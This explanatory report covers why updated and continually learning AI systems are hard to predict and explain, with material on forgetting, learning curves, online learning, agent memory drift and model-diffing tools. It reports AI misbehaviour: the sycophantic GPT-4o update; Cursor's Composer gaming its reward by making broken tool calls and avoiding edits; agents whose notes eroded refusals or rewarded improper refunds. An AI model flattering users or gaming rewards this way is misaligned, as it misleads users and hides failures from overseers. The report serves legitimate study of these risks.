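Finally, they tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In the three examples they report, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. But the old version also failed some questions that the new one would have answered correctly, and comparing the versions clearly improved overall accuracy in only one example, by 1.8 points. That example was a programming test with only 17 flips, and they picked the signals after seeing the results. The models were also small, and none reasoned at length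 before answering, so a better signal may exist for today's leading models. For now, a company that updates a model should test it on its own important cases.

### How further training causes forgetting

When an update consists of further training, a single training step can show how answers get lost. Each step changes the weights so as to reduce the error on a new example. Let g_new be the gradient of that error, the direction in weight space in which the error rises fastest. The step moves the weights by −η · g_new, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the error on an old case changes by about

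Δℓ_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old is the gradient of the error on the old case. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the old case improves too. If they point in opposing directions, the old case gets worse. When training uses only new examples, the loss no longer includes the old case, so later steps have no reason to repair the damage. After many steps, the result can be the catastrophic forgetting that continual learning tries to prevent.

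Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted the answers lost in this way. Zhang took a model that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions about images and trained it further to choose "none of the above" when a question had no valid answer. After the training, it did so on 87.5% of such questions, up from 54.6%. But on 5,626 questions that did have an answer, it lost 140 right answers, a flip rate of 2.5% of all the questions, and fixed only 33 errors. On a separate set of 912 answerable questions, the same model lost 4 right answers and fixed 5 errors, so the rate of loss varied a good deal between the two sets.

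With a gentler method called EmbLoRA, the model lost 62 right answers and fixed 41 errors, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points. Of the 62 lost answers, 17 were among the 57 that the model had learned to get right in its previous round of training, so recently learned answers were especially easy to lose in this test.

Zhang's own method does not change the model's weights. A small classifier estimates how likely a question is to have an answer, and if the estimate is low enough, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". At the most cautious setting, the system lost no right answers on the 5,626 questions and identified 61.9% of the unanswerable ones. A looser setting raised that to 74.1% but lost 8 right answers. The filter can't correct the model's errors on answerable questions, but it makes the update much easier to understand. Any answer that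 changes becomes "none of the above", so users don't have to learn a new set of wrong answers.

Researchers disagree about whether they can predict forgetting from how far training moves a model's output probabilities. Sheng and Lu cite two studies from 2025, one by Shenfeld and colleagues that found this a strong and consistent predictor, and one by Howard Chen and colleagues that found it limited and inconsistent. Both studies measured forgetting across whole tasks. Jin and Ren have predicted which individual examples a model will forget, but their method needs statistics from repeated training runs, which users don't have when they receive a finished update.

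### Why more data can make a model worse

A developer can avoid this kind of forgetting by training a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. However, *On Safety in Machine Learning* (Viering, 2023) shows that, contrary to what most people would expect, more data of the same kind can make a model less accurate, even on average over many random samples and with no drift in the data.

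A learning curve plots a model's expected error against the number of training examples. The curve is monotone if the error never rises as the number of examples grows. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes several ways the error can rise, including peaking and dipping.

In **peaking**, the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as training examples are added. With some simple linear methods, the peak comes when the number of examples about equals the number of input features. Suppose a triage model of this kind uses 100 facts about each patient. With data on exactly 100 patients, usually only one set of weights fits the data perfectly, including any chance patterns, and those weights may be extreme. With fewer patients, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the method uses the smallest. With many more patients, the chance patterns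 tend to average out. A hospital that went from 50 patients to 100 could therefore get a worse model, although increasing the number to 1,000 would fix the problem.

In **dipping**, the error falls at first, then rises and never returns to its lowest level, however much data the model gets. Loog and Viering trace this to a combination of two conditions: none of the models the method can produce fits the problem exactly, and training reduces a different measure of error from the one users care about. For example, a method might minimise the squared distance between its scores and the right answers, while the hospital counts wrong decisions. More data then helps the method find the model with the smallest squared distance, which may make more wrong decisions than a model trained on less data.

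Such curves occur in practice, though they are a minority. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested more than twenty common learning methods on 72 datasets and found that 11.1% of the learning curves rose significantly at some point. The paper's headline figure of 14% also includes curves that never rose but had an irregular shape. Chance alone could produce at most about 5% of such findings. The rate depended heavily on the method, with irregular or rising curves on 58% of datasets for one type of support vector machine, 28% for small neural networks and 1.5% for decision trees. All the data were tabular and the methods used default settings, so these percentages are weak evidence about large language models.

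Curves that rise are also harder to forecast. When Yan and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for the rising curves as for the others. A hospital should therefore be careful about extending the curve from its first year of records to predict how much a second year will improve its triage model.

Viering proposes a wrapper that works with any learning method. It sets aside some of the incoming data, tests each new model on that data and adopts the model only if it is significantly better than the current one. He proves that the resulting learning curve is monotone with a certain probability. The wrapper protects average performance but not individual answers, so given enough test data, it would accept the update from 80% to 85% accuracy that made Marvin's teammates perform worse.

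### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after its tests had failed to show how the model's behaviour had changed. The company had finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

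The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so the exact cause remained uncertain.

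Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good results. The company later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe, since a model that flatters people is likely to get good ratings from them.

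OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and it explained too little about what had changed in its release notes. People who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice therefore had little reason to expect different behaviour. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

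OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It could reverse the update so quickly because it had kept the old version's weights unchanged. Once OpenAI restored that version, people's earlier knowledge of its behaviour applied again.

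## Online and continual learning: predicting a system that learns while in use

Restoring an old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can work when a model changes every few months. But a model that learns from its users may change several times a day, leaving people little time to get to know one version before the next replaces it.

### One update cycle

Cursor, a program for writing software, had a model called Tab that learned while in use. As a programmer types, Tab predicts the next edit and may show it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained Tab on its users' responses. Tab receives the code and what the programmer is doing in it, then either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. If it shows one, the programmer accepts or rejects it, and the company converts this feedback into a reward. Training changes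 the weights so that actions which earned high rewards become more likely. The company then sends the changed model to users and repeats the cycle.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

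This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training should lead the model to show nothing when the chance is lower. An observer who knows the reward can therefore predict the general direction of change. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But a particular programmer can't tell from the reward which suggestions will disappear.

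Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so each version served tens of millions. The weights stayed fixed between updates, so users were dealing with a quick succession of frozen models. If a system updated after every example, an observer would have even less time with each version.

### What a regret bound promises

The theory of online learning does offer guarantees about systems like this. Most of them concern regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option, chosen with hindsight:

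R = L_learner − min_i L_i

L_i is the total loss the learner would have had by following option i throughout.

A standard example is the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s. Suppose a hospital has ten rules, called experts, for predicting whether a patient needs a bed. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. For each patient, Hedge picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives that expert's answer. When the outcome is known, Hedge multiplies each wrong expert's weight by e^−η, where η sets how fast it learns.

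For N experts and T patients, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected regret is at most

(ln N) / η + ηT / 8

The first term is the regret from not knowing at the start which expert is best, and the second is the regret from reacting to chance. Faster learning shrinks the first term but increases the second. The bound is smallest, at √(T ln N / 2), when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal. With 10 experts and 10,000 patients, η is about 0.043, each term is about 53.6, and the expected regret is at most about 107.

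This guarantee is strong in one respect, because it holds without assuming that patients stay similar over time, and even if someone has arranged the sequence of patients to make Hedge do badly. If the best expert would have made 1,000 errors, Hedge will make at most about 1,107 on average over its random choices, or roughly one more error per hundred patients.

However, the bound limits only the total number of extra errors. All 107 could fall in one fortnight, or on patients with broken hips, without violating the bound. A nurse can't use it to tell whether the next answer will be right. She can't use it to forecast Hedge's total errors either, because nobody knows beforehand how many errors the best expert will make. If the best of the ten experts makes 4,000 errors, Hedge can have low regret and still be wrong about four patients in ten.

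Hedge's individual answers can also be hard to predict. At this learning rate, an expert has to make about 16 more errors than another before its weight falls to half the other's, so while the experts' records are similar, Hedge chooses almost evenly among the ten. An observer who knew all the weights could calculate the probability of each answer, but where the experts disagree, the answer would still depend on a random draw.

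### Why the learner's future depends on more than its rule

To predict what a model will do in six months, an observer needs to know what data it will receive and in what order. A very simple online model might store one number, its estimate of the chance that a patient with chest pain needs a bed. The estimate starts at 0.5 and, after each such patient, moves halfway towards the outcome, which is 1 if the patient needed a bed and 0 if they went home.

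| Order of outcomes | After patient 1 | After patient 2 | After patient 3 | After patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, bed, home, home | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Home, home, bed, bed | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Both rows contain the same four patients, but the model ends up predicting "home" in one and "bed" in the other. A batch model that took the average would give 0.5 for both. Smaller steps would make the order matter less but would also make the model slower to adapt to drift. Drift also makes the model harder to predict. For example, an observer in 2019 would have had to foresee the pandemic to predict what a learning version of the Perth triage model would do in 2021.

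Users can also steer a learner, deliberately or not. In the first row, two false reports of "bed" after the fourth patient would raise the estimate from 0.22 to 0.80. Real systems usually change less with each report, but the people who give them feedback may have different interests from the developer's. For example, a customer may give a high rating to an agent that hands out money.

A model's outputs can also change its future data, as when bed forecasts lead doctors to admit more patients. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem a formal treatment and called it performative prediction. If θ stands for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use, the expected loss is

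PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Here z is a case and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on it. Changing θ changes both the model's answers and the cases it will be judged on.

Suppose a hospital's daily admissions equal 20 plus half the number its model forecasts. A forecast of 20 leads to 30 admissions, so the retrained model forecasts 30. That forecast leads to 35 admissions, the next leads to 37.5, and with further retraining both forecasts and admissions settle at 40. At that point the forecast is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it, a state that Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. The model would score very well on an accuracy check, although half of those 40 admissions happen only because of the forecast.

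If admissions were instead 20 plus 1.2 times the forecast, a forecast of 20 would lead to 44, then about 73, then about 107, until the hospital ran out of beds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles when the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. An observer therefore has to know how strongly people will react to the model, which depends on the doctors and managers as much as on the software.

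Regret bounds don't solve this problem because they compare the learner with the best expert on the patients who actually came. If the hospital had followed that expert from the start, different patients might have come.

Cursor's Tab has the same loop. Users can accept or reject only the suggestions it shows, and its training method needs data from the current version. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that the company could get this data only by deploying the changed model and seeing how it behaved. The data used to train each new version therefore did not exist until the previous version was in use.

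### When the feedback teaches the wrong thing

Cursor used a similar method for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that turned billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards and could produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

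It also produced two unwanted behaviours. Composer uses tools, for instance to read a file, and the company at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, but the company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

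Cursor's engineers designed these rewards but still had to correct them after the behaviour appeared. So knowing the learning rule in full is not enough to predict what a large model will learn from it. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done complain when the model fails them. That helps only if users see the behaviour as a problem, and many users of GPT-4o liked being flattered.

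Frequent updates also leave less time to notice faults before the next version. OpenAI took about two days after the GPT-4o release was complete to recognise the problem. A model on a five-hour cycle could go through nine more versions in that time. Cursor ran tests before each release to catch significant declines, but tests of average performance can miss negative flips, as they can with slower updates.

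### What people see when they watch a robot learn

Few researchers have studied what observers understand about a machine while it is learning. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, did so in two studies. Participants watched videos of reinforcement learners rather than teaching them, so they could not influence the behaviour they were trying to understand.

In the first study, nine people watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and described what they thought was going on. Their comments fell into four groups: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Some of the goals they inferred were not part of the agent's reward, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible. Someone who believed the agent had this goal would expect it to avoid risks even where a risky shortcut earned more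 reward.

In the second study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots. One learned to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other learned to push a box of medication across a table. Each person watched both robots at an early, a middle and a late stage of learning, estimated how much each had learned, and answered questions on the four themes. The researchers sorted the 816 responses into finer categories.

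People could tell that the robots were improving. Their estimates rose over time, and they noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the other robot faster later, which matched the rewards the robots earned. But they described the learning in human terms, writing that robots remembered where the vases were, or divided the room into quadrants and searched them in turn. Only eight responses explicitly mentioned mechanisms from machine learning. The wording of the questions encouraged human descriptions to some extent, since participants were asked what goals and knowledge the robot had, and the interviewers in the first study had asked about the agent's "brain".

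Neither study scored predictions of future behaviour, so Hilpert and colleagues provide evidence that people can see how far a simple robot has progressed, but not that they can predict what it will do next.

Seeing a machine's internal predictions may help users more than watching its behaviour. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022) reviews devices that learn while people use them, and reports that users consistently distrusted systems whose internal predictions they could not see. When people in one experiment could see the predictions, even as raw numbers, they understood the system and made good decisions with it. In another, people positioned a robotic third arm more precisely when vibrations on their own arm conveyed how much force the system predicted in its motors. Such a signal comes from the current model, so it changes as the model learns.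 But it covers only one quantity over a short period, and there is no equally simple number from which a user could predict what a language model is about to do.

### Which products learn from use

Most widely used language-model products that learn from use now do so by changing their stored notes rather than the model's weights. ChatGPT has saved memories since April 2024. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past conversations without users asking. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026, first for paying users in the United States. The new version revises notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a note that the trip has taken place. Users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored.

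In May 2026, Anthropic launched a process, also called dreaming, for Managed Agents, its service for companies that build agents on Claude models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process can read up to 100 past sessions and the existing notes, remove duplicates and outdated entries, and write a new set of notes while keeping the old one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of Harvey, whose agents do legal work. In Harvey's own tests, the agents completed about six times as many tasks once they could carry lessons between sessions.

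An engineer who wants to know why an agent has started to behave differently can read what changed in these notes, which nobody can do with a list of altered weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each note came from, and developers can return to an earlier version.

Cursor is the exception because it changed its model's weights in response to users. By the end of November 2026, it had become Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that it kept the agent software that had made it popular. It is unclear from this whether its new owner still updates a model every few hours.

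### How stored notes change behaviour

The notes an agent writes for itself can be easy to read and still have effects that are hard to foresee. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B repair software for three rounds and write down strategies from its experience. They then gave it harmful programming requests. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with the notes. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. An observer who followed the agent's progress on repairs would have had no obvious reason to expect this.

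The researchers also tested seven leading models of the time on 40 invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, an action that had earned good ratings before was wrong for the new case. A medical agent whose notes favoured reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases with the notes, and in none without them. Telling the models to treat the notes as references rather than rules reduced the rate to 51.4%.

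For prediction, the timing of such changes may matter as much as their size. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to earn ratings. An observer relying on the first 50 rounds of good behaviour would have had a very low two-time loss up to round 50 and a high one at round 60. Because this was a small test in one simulated setting, it shows that such a collapse is possible but cannot be used to estimate how often one happens.

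Comparing an agent with notes to one without them doesn't show whether the content of the notes matters or just their presence. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, separated the two by adding a comparison with neutral notes of the same length and style. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 105 professional tasks in which the agent had to choose settings for a tool. In one task, the notes recorded that the user likes to skim novels, and the agent had to merge a large product catalogue. The risk was that it would choose a "quick" data check instead of a "comprehensive" one.

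With irrelevant notes like this, between 38% and 83% of the important settings changed for the worse, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as large an effect as possible, so these rates describe a worst case. Only part of the effect depended on shared words such as "quick". When the researchers swapped the notes between scenarios to remove such overlaps, the effect was still 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

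Dabas and colleagues also tried three common memory systems that select what to store automatically. These often dropped the context of a remark and saved it as a general instruction. Repeated summarising can have a similar result, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls semantic drift. The paper distinguishes this from procedural drift, in which an agent keeps reinforcing a poor way of doing a task, and goal drift, in which accumulated biases pull it away from its original instructions. For example, a triage agent might note that a nurse wants short answers about minor injuries. If a later summary dropped "about minor injuries", the agent would then give short answers about heart attacks too.

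It is still uncertain how fast such drift builds up in deployed agents. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but that number comes from a simulation of 847 workflows. It is a projection that needs testing on real agents before developers use it to decide how often to inspect them.

### Saved tools, workflows and weights

Agents can also save programs they write and reuse them. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but carried a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Some of these failures came from flaws in the tool, and others from using a sound tool on a task it didn't suit. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers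 from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The 65.5% average doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reuse, since a newly written tool might also have been unsafe.

Some agents revise the sequence of steps they follow. After 20 rounds of automatic improvement on programming problems, one such system refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. Its new workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. A person who read the workflow before using it would probably have approved it because it looked harmless.

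Safety declined gradually when Shao and colleagues changed models' weights, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each on programming tasks that the models set themselves, and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. An observer could extend such a trend, unlike the service agent's sudden collapse, but the decline was hard to reverse. Further safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. Another agent, which trained on its own failures at using a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites. This loss of caution resembles catastrophic forgetting.

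All these systems learn by a fixed rule that people wrote. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment without such a rule. A model with 27 billion weights received those weights and its graded answers, identified the causes of its errors, and edited the weights directly. It tested each edit on practice problems and kept only those that worked. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it improved over eight sessions in a row. Smaller models in the same family either made no edits or damaged themselves.

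Observers of Tab or Hedge could read the learning rule, even if they could not foresee the data. Liu's experiment, which is research and not a product, removes that advantage because the model's own reasoning determines each edit, and each edit may change that reasoning. Someone trying to predict the eighth session would first have to predict the previous seven.

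## Explaining a model that keeps changing

People who rely on a model that learns in use may need two explanations. One describes how the model works now, for example that the triage model relies mostly on how patients arrived. The other describes what has changed, for example that the model has come to rely less on age since March. A nurse who is new to the model needs only the first, but one who has used it since March also needs the second so that she can drop expectations that no longer hold.

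A record of the model's accuracy can't replace either explanation. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) followed a model that learned from a stream of electricity-market records. One input was empty for roughly the first 20,000 records. The model later began to rely on it, a change that a graph of performance alone would not have shown.

### Why an explanation goes out of date

One common explanation is the partial dependence plot, a graph of how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw one for age, the hospital would set every patient's age to 20, average the model's forecasts, and repeat for 30, 40 and so on. *iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) describes how each kind of drift affects such a plot.

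When the right answers change (real drift), a learning model adapts and the old curve becomes wrong. The old curve may still be right if only the inputs change (virtual drift), but it may cover the wrong range. If a retirement village opens nearby, for example, the hospital will need the part of the curve for 85-year-olds, which the plot may not include.

With 10,000 stored patients and 20 points on the age axis, redrawing the plot after every patient would take 200,000 runs of the model each time. Many online learners also don't keep their old examples. The hospital could instead update the explanation a little with each new example, just as online learning updates the model.

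### A running measure of what the model relies on

Permutation feature importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, scrambles one input across a whole dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. The more it rises, the more the model relies on that input. The original method needs a fixed model and a complete dataset. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, adapted it to a model that changes with every example. For the input "age", each new patient leads to four steps:

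1. Run the model on the patient's notes and record its error.
2. Replace the patient's age with that of an earlier patient, leave everything else the same, and record the error again.
3. Subtract the error in step 1 from the error in step 2.
4. Fold the difference into a running average.

Suppose a patient needed a bed, which counts as 1, and the model's forecast was 0.9, an error of 0.1. With another patient's age, the forecast falls to 0.3 and the error rises to 0.7, so the difference is 0.60. The running average then changes according to

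φ_t = (1 − α) · φ_{t−1} + α · λ_t

Here φ is the running average, λ_t is the new difference and α is the weight given to it. If the average was 0.20, the new difference is 0.60 and α is 0.1, the new average is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24.

A single difference is a very noisy measurement, because a different replacement age might have left the forecast almost unchanged or even improved it. A small weight smooths out more of this noise but delays the response to a real change. The table shows this trade-off for an importance that jumps to a new level and stays there, assuming the noise is independent across measurements.

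| Weight α | Roughly equivalent to averaging the last | Patients until the average covers half the jump | Remaining noise, as a share of the noise in one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 patients | 7 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 199 patients | 69 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 1,999 patients | 693 | 2% |

Fumagalli and colleagues found weights between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments. With a weight of 0.001 at a hospital that sees 200 patients a day, half of a sudden change would show up after about three and a half days.

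Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if neither the model nor the data change, any systematic error in the average shrinks exponentially, and that a smaller weight limits the remaining noise. For a changing model, they prove that the systematic error is at most

δ_S + δ + O((1 − α)^t)

The last term shrinks over time. The other two, δ_S and δ, limit how much the outputs of earlier versions may differ from the current version's when the chosen input is scrambled and when it is intact, respectively. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model is changing fast, which is also when an observer most needs the explanation.

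The choice of which earlier patient supplies the replacement value also matters. After virtual drift, old values can produce combinations that no longer occur, and the model's errors on these are a poor guide to what it relies on now. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on the electricity data by swapping the most important input with another partway through. The importance scores became badly skewed when they drew replacements evenly from all past records, but matched those from repeated full calculations when they favoured recent records.

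### Scores that add up, and curves that show direction

A score of 0.24 shows that age matters more than an input with a score of 0.10, but it is hard to interpret by itself. Muschalik and colleagues designed iSAGE so that the scores add up to the reduction in error from using the model's individual forecasts instead of giving every patient its average forecast. If the average forecast had an error of 0.40 and the triage model had one of 0.15, the scores would add up to about 0.25, perhaps 0.12 for age, 0.08 for means of arrival and 0.05 for the complaint. For each new patient, iSAGE hides all the inputs, reveals them one by one in random order, and credits each with the fall in error when it is revealed. It then updates a running average for each input, as iPFI does. The proofs for iSAGE cover only a fixed model and stable data.

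iSAGE hides an input by replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can change the explanation. In one test, a model learned from artificial loan applications in which an applicant's commission depended on their salary. When iSAGE took replacement values from any recent applicant, commission appeared important. When it used only values that fitted the applicant's other details, commission had no significant importance, because the salary already contained the same information. Both results are correct, but the first measures how much the model relies on commission, while the second measures how much commission adds to the other details. Anyone who compares March's scores with September's should therefore check that both come from the same replacement method.

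Muschalik and colleagues also measured how accurately iSAGE follows a sudden change. Calculating the true scores of a continuously learning model at every step would take too much computing, so they built streams that switched between several fixed models, whose scores they had calculated beforehand. They compared iSAGE with a method that uses the same amount of computing to recalculate the scores from the latest 500 examples. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores over 20 repetitions.

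| How often the model switched | iSAGE | Latest 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 0.034 | 0.248 |
| Sometimes | 0.027 | 0.183 |
| Rarely | 0.015 | 0.061 |

Even with the latest 1,000 examples and 20 times as many runs of the model, the simpler method still had an error of 0.420 when switches were frequent, compared with 0.038 for iSAGE. Just after a switch, the simpler method applies the new model to many examples from before the switch and gives them the same weight as new ones. But it sometimes reached the correct scores sooner than iSAGE, which moves towards them gradually.

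iPDP keeps a partial dependence plot up to date, which shows whether a higher age makes the model more or less likely to forecast a bed. Importance scores don't show this. In one experiment, Muschalik and colleagues trained a model on two inputs and changed the data after 20,000 examples. One input, which had raised the chance of a positive answer, now lowered it, and its average value moved from 100 to 200. The importance scores could reveal that something had happened, but only the plot showed that the effect had reversed and that the input now covered a different range.

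A stream of such curves can also be used to explain change. On the electricity data, Muschalik and colleagues turned each curve into a single score and ran a standard drift detector on the scores. Whenever it detected a change, they saved the current curve. The curve for the input that had been empty was first flat, then U-shaped, then closer to a straight line. An engineer could look at these few saved curves instead of tens of thousands of updates.

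### Comparing two versions of a neural network

These methods suit models with a few named inputs. A language model's input may be thousands of words long, and the importance of the 512th word would mean little. In model diffing, researchers instead compare the internal activity of two checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that model diffing may be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computing than the original training and probably changes the model less.

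One tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers run both checkpoints on the same text and record the activity in one layer of each. They then train a small network to describe both recordings with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model made from it, the descriptions are

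h_base(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^base and h_chat(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^chat

(leaving out a constant). Here f_j(x) is how strongly feature j is active on text x, which is the same for both models. The vectors d_j^base and d_j^chat are the feature's contributions to each model's activity. If the two vectors have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If d_j^base is close to zero and d_j^chat is not, the feature seems to be specific to the chat model.

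That last inference can be wrong, because Minder and colleagues found that the original training method could shrink a feature's base vector to zero even when the base model did represent the concept. On the small model Gemma 2 2B, it identified 3,176 features as specific to the chat version, but most were not. A different training rule, which keeps only the most active features, largely solved the problem. The features found with this rule included one for false statements by the user, one for personal questions to the model, and several for different reasons to refuse a request. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

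Minder and colleagues then tested how much of the difference in behaviour the features explained. They used the crosscoder's features to shift the base model's activity towards the chat model's, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78% of the gap in predicted probabilities over the first nine words or word parts they measured, but only 59% over whole answers. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations.

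A replacement model may have a different design from its predecessor, which makes the two harder to compare. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different developers using a method that reserves some features for each model from the start. It reports a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening or weakening a feature usually changed the model's answers as expected. In tests on artificial data, the method found more of the real differences than earlier crosscoders, but generally also reported more false ones.

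Model diffing is attractive for safety mainly because nobody has to know beforehand what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, though this is speculation. They mention that Anthropic used it to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became aware during training that it was being tested. The method may be least reliable after narrow fine-tuning, such as the training on insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave outside coding too. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes such training causes.

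### Whether old tools still work on a new version

Researchers who already have tools that explain the old version of a model may want to reuse them on the new one. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a single model's activity into features, much as a crosscoder does for two models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* that autoencoders trained on a base model usually described the chat version well too, but failed to do so for one early Gemma model.

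A feature can carry over from a base model to its chat version while its relation to behaviour changes. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six models and found that autoencoders trained on the base versions described the chat versions only 7 to 9% worse. But where the two versions' activity differed clearly, only 10 to 50% of the active features were the same. In Gemma 2 2B, only five features were among the 64 that responded most specifically to harmful requests in both versions. Removing a direction built from the chat version's 64 features cut the chat version's share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base version's 64 cut it only to about 70%. An engineer who used the base version's features to explain why the chat version refuses requests would therefore be looking mostly at the wrong ones.

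Another common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that detects one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The table gives each probe's AUROC and the angle by which further training rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

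| Base model | AUROC on the base model | On the reasoning model | On the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (35°) | 0.872 (34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35°) | 0.925 (24°) |
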